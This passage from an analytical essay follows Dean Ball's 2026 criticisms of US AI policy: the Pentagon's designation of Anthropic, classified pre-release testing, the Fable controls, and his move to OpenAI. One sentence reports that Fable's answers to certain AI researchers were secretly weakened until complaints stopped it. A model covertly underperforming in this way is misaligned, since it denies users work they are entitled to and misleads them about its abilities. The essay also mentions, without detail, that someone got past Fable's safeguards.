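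He also took seriously the Pentagon's worries that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, or that its terms might end up applying to the military through another contractor that had built Claude into its own product. He thought the Pentagon could have dealt with both by cancelling the contract and writing a procurement rule against such terms. Instead it chose a label that, he said, the government had reserved for companies under a foreign adversary's control, such as Huawei. It had not even applied the label to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ball called Hegseth's threat an attempt at "corporate murder" and an attack on private property.

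Ball discussed how powerful AI will become in only one passage of the essay. He wrote that the administration thought AI had begun to plateau around GPT-5 and treated it as a "normal" technology. If officials were right, he argued, AI would soon be a commodity, and foreign customers could easily go elsewhere if the government frightened them. If he was right and AI was improving fast, customers might accept the risk because they needed the best models, but the government had then made an enemy of the industry that was about to produce "the most powerful technology ever conceived".

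This is the clearest claim by a former insider that he and the administration disagreed about AI itself. It is much better evidence of how Ball saw his former colleagues than of what the Pentagon believed. He named nobody, and he had left government almost seven months earlier. His description fits what Sacks and Krishnan had said in August 2025, but neither of them worked at the Pentagon. Officials told Politico that the White House knew about Mythos by February, so some of its staff may already have stopped believing in a plateau.

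The designation is compatible with either belief. An official who thought the leading models were much alike would see little loss in dropping one supplier, and one who expected AI to decide wars might be even less willing to let a company set conditions on its use.

The formal designation that followed rested on a procurement statute and fell short of Hegseth's threat. Ball warned against calling this a retreat, fearing it would encourage officials to go further, in a post reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*). In June he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would "have totally resigned" over the designation had he still been in government. Saying so after he had left carried little risk, but it does show that he would have broken with the administration over an issue unrelated to AI forecasts.

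In the same interview, Ball described milder consequences than *Clawed* might have led readers to expect. The Pentagon was winding down its use of Anthropic's models and the two sides were still in court, but other agencies had apparently heard that the label did not apply to them. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept its contract and, according to press reports Ball cited, followed Anthropic's two limits. He said this ambiguity was perhaps even healthy.

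### Secret tests and the fear of a monopoly

Ball did not object to the government testing AI models. In a New York Times essay of 4 May 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball 2026), he and a co-author from the other party complained that Washington "lacks urgency" and that the country had no strong plan for AI's dangers. The criticism was surprising from the drafter of the Action Plan, though it fits his regret that the plan contained so little on governance. The next day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, he published the essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* and a proposal in Lawfare for voluntary vetting of models before release. Kevin Frazier, his co-author on the proposal, later wrote in Lawfare that the testing section of Trump's June order resembled the "kick the tires" period they had suggested.

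Ball criticised the order anyway, mainly because the tests would be classified and the intelligence agencies would run them. He expected that in practice the NSA would do this, and he praised its cyber expertise. He described a future in which officials test models the public does not know exist, against standards nobody may disclose, and then decide alone which abilities to restrict and how to use them. He thought a government monopoly on frontier AI was one path to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, and said he would think so whoever was president.

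Ball also argued that when a few officials decide in secret, their mistakes go uncorrected. He thinks of a society as a kind of computer in which everyone works on part of a problem at once. If officials publish a proposal, people outside government can find its faults, and Congress can use what they find. This argument does not depend on superintelligence, though he thought it mattered more because AI might be one of the most important technologies ever.

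By late June Ball thought events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), he wrote that the order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The administration had forced Fable off the market, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was going only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball said that literally nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, since even the administration did not seem to know. The law firm Steptoe reported that about 20 organisations approved by the White House had access to the flagship model, with no public list and no way to apply.

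Sacks had given Trump much the same warning in May, when he said voluntary vetting could turn into licensing. Although Sacks had called AGI overhyped and Ball expected superintelligence, both distrusted the order for the same reason. Ball also objected on economic grounds. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)), he argued that AI companies have to recover their costs in the few months before a model falls behind the frontier, so each week of delay reduces their income. He borrowed Sacks's point that data centres were essential to the American economy, adding that they were meant to serve customers worldwide and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

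The evidence for approval in practice is fairly good, at least for that June, but the evidence for a monopoly is weaker, since the government was choosing OpenAI's customers rather than keeping the model for itself. Fable also came back after eighteen days, and the Commerce Department ended up running the reviews. Ball was warning about where such a system could lead, and a few months of practice can't settle that.

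### Fifteen officials out of twenty

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that officials were improvising a system for governing AI from scratch. In his most quoted complaint about his former colleagues, he said that, by his count, 15 of the 20 officials involved lacked much "context for AI". They reminded him of Washington in the spring of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, when politicians wanted to regulate everything before they calmed down. He didn't blame the officials personally, and asked what else anyone expected them to do.

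His figures are a spoken estimate, and by that estimate five people did know the subject. The June essay was harsher. SmarterX quotes him as writing that nobody he knew in the administration had "any frontier AI experience", and that senior officials had fired a technical expert within days of hiring them to run CAISI. By "frontier AI experience" he probably meant having worked at a company that builds the leading models. Ball had none himself when he drafted the Action Plan, so he can hardly think sensible policy requires it. The firing is the more serious charge, because the government had already found someone with the right knowledge.

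Ball gave his fullest example in *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional on 16 June, four days after the Fable controls. He asked readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration. A company that has long campaigned for stricter rules releases a powerful drug without using a new voluntary safety review. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. It is unclear whether officials want a fix for that one side effect, a fix for all side effects, or an apology.

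Ball thought Anthropic had good reason to believe it could release Fable. Sacks had suggested in the spring that Anthropic raised false alarms about safety, and had then praised OpenAI for making a model of similar ability widely available. Michael had said, correctly in Ball's view, that AI in general had a cyber problem and that Mythos was only one case of it. Ten days before the controls, Trump had signed an order with a clause against mandatory licensing. But Ball called it naive to rely on any of this while the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon and supporting Democratic candidates. He blamed both sides and called Anthropic's people obstinate and too literal.

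Ball thought that when officials learned someone had got past Fable's safeguards, they had too little time and technical knowledge to judge how serious this was, and disliked Anthropic too much. Steptoe quotes him as unable to tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Officials could have had either motive without holding any view about AGI.

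Ball wanted Congress to pass a law that would bind officials as well as companies. He followed the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in separating questions of value from technical ones. Anthropic had at first secretly weakened Fable's answers to people doing certain kinds of AI research, but stopped after complaints. Ball thought voters and politicians could judge that practice for themselves because it was a question of fairness. He would have competing private bodies, under public supervision, judge how dangerous a particular flaw in a model's safeguards is. By March he was a policy fellow at Fathom, an organisation associated with that model of regulation (Hoover Institution, 2026).

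Others who had not worked in the administration reached a similar judgement about its policymaking. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), also published on 16 June, blamed gutted agencies, contradictory impulses about regulation and the influence of outside interests. This explanation differs from Ball's, since a government can lack expertise because it dismissed its experts.

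### A plan 30 to 40 percent done

Ball was more positive about the Action Plan's progress. In June he told The Cognitive Revolution that, treated as a to-do list, the plan was "probably 30% to 40% done", which he thought was pretty good for eleven months. That would be 31 to 41 of its 103 recommended actions. He did not list the completed actions, and his figure is partly a guess because it includes work that he said someone would need a security clearance to see.

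Most of his examples were about building and using AI. The federal energy regulator was about to speed up the connection of very large electricity users to the grid. The armed forces were adopting AI, and the government was helping start-ups that make autonomous machines. He also praised the government's work on nuclear power, though he admitted this was not directly in the plan. An official who thought of AI as ordinary software would have welcomed all these results.

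Ball was more critical of cabinet secretaries, whom he called "fundamentally very reactive", than of the lower-ranking staff carrying out the plan. He thought the administration had at first taken the risks too lightly and had then overcorrected. He thought officials were responding in ways that "don't actually deal with the risks", but he did not think they had become too worried.

This suggests that differences in rank and attention to AI divided the administration more than differences in belief did. A civil servant working on grid connections has a written task and a year to do it, while a treasury secretary also has to think about banks, tariffs and tax, and deals with AI only when something goes wrong. If so, the administration could have swung from playing down Mythos to banning Fable without anyone changing their mind about how transformative AI would be, once the subject passed from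 people who followed it daily to people who had just heard of it.

Limited attention explains a good deal, but it doesn't explain the views of the original White House team. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios spent much or all of their time on AI. Sacks and Kratsios had put their names to the plan, and Kratsios had defended it before Congress. All three still expected less from AI than Ball did. Attention also depends partly on belief, because a cabinet secretary who thought superintelligence might arrive under the next president would presumably have found time to read the plan's 23 pages.

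In March, Ball had given a different explanation, writing that the administration thought AI was levelling off. Both accounts could be true if most senior officials had never thought much about the question. They could have picked up the view that AI was a normal technology from confident-sounding colleagues and dropped it quickly when Mythos alarmed the banks, which would also explain why the change was so abrupt. But this is only an interpretation of Ball's remarks, and he has a reason to prefer his June account, in which the people who read his plan did well and those who didn't made the mistakes.

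Ball hoped the administration was in a phase when it could learn quickly, and said things might look very different in three months. By the end of September, six companies had promised Trump outside audits, similar to the private checking he had wanted.

### What officials answered

Michael replied in July, mostly with insults. According to Axios, he wrote on X that every industry has its "supreme village idiot" and that Ball was AI's. He also said Ball's IQ was about 40 points lower than Ball imagined.

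The underlying dispute was about Chinese AI. Ball had said the administration would eventually decide that its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around using Chinese models. He meant that even without a ban, a bank or hospital might avoid a Chinese model for fear that its regulator would object. He pointed out that the Pentagon and other agencies already blocked their own staff from using such models, and that regulated companies had noticed. Michael answered that the agencies had done this through a "democratic process" and "not some Deep State scheme".

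Michael's reply addressed the substance, but on a slightly different point. He defended the legitimacy of the bans on government staff, while Ball's claim was about their effect on private companies, which could be the same even if the agencies had acted properly.

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. The question was fair because Ball worked for OpenAI, which would gain if American customers became nervous about Chinese models. Companies can download and run some Chinese models without paying for their training, which, as the magazine Palladium explained, gives them a cost advantage over companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that train their own. Ball replied that he had predicted the administration would engage in "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", but had not recommended it.

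His earlier writing supports him to some extent. In *Clawed*, more than three months before he announced the OpenAI job, he wrote that no company with meaningful government business would use DeepSeek because the regulatory risk was too high. He also complained there that the Anthropic designation spread the same fear to American software. He had not yet called this the administration's best strategy, and doing so, even as a prediction, was easy to read as advice.

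In August, the three unnamed officials who disputed Ball's role in drafting the plan also told the New York Post that hiring him could damage OpenAI's relationship with the White House. According to SmarterX, OpenAI replied that his job was research, not lobbying.

None of these officials seems to have replied in public to Ball's main charges, that secret testing could concentrate power and that the people running policy lacked background in AI. The best replies come from outside this exchange. The June order contains the clause against licensing, and officials told Politico they had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before imposing the Fable controls. The clearest statement of the government's case for the designation is in *Clawed*, where Ball set out the Pentagon's worries before arguing that it had chosen the wrong remedy. No one in the exchange mentioned his forecast of superintelligence.

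### Writing from inside OpenAI

Ball announced on 18 June that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. He described the frontier lab as a new kind of institution that he wanted to help shape, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not think clearly about such companies from outside. He said this was partly because labs would increasingly make their most important decisions, such as how to use their newest model to build the next one, before any public release. He kept the right to publish his own views, and OpenAI did not ask to review the interview. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing".

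How much weight to give each criticism depends partly on its date. *Clawed* came out in March and defended a company that would soon be his employer's rival. He attacked the testing order when Trump signed it on 2 June, about two weeks before the announcement, when he was presumably already talking to OpenAI. By 26 June, when he wrote that government delays were ruining the economics of frontier labs, the government was holding back OpenAI's newest model. That argument may well be correct, but it is the one that most needs support from someone else.

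Ball's job at OpenAI does not fully explain what he said that month. He called the Fable controls baffling in posts that Mowshowitz reprinted in thezvi, pointing out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain America's best models. The controls had removed a competitor's product from the market, which could have helped OpenAI. But OpenAI had good reason to fear the same treatment, and a precedent that protected Anthropic would protect it too. Ball's preference for public release over secret government use also suits a company that sells access to its models, although he had worried about concentrated power, including OpenAI's, well before he worked there.
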